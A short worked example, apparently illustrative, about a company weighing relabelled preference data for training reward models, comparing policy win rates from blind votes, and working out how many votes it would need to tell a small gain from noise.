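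Training on the forum pairs first would avoid the relabelling, but its half-point gain over the base is too small to count. Adding the relabelled source gained a full point, so the company trains policies with the base, raw and relabelled reward models and collects 2,400 blind votes on each comparison with the base policy. The policy trained with the raw source's reward model wins 46.7% of the votes, a clear loss. The relabelled source's policy wins 51.5%, which is within the two-point margin of error around 50%. If the true rate is 51.5%, the company would need about 4,300 votes to expect a result outside the margin of error. It also has to decide whether a gain that small would justify relabelling all 60,000 pairs.
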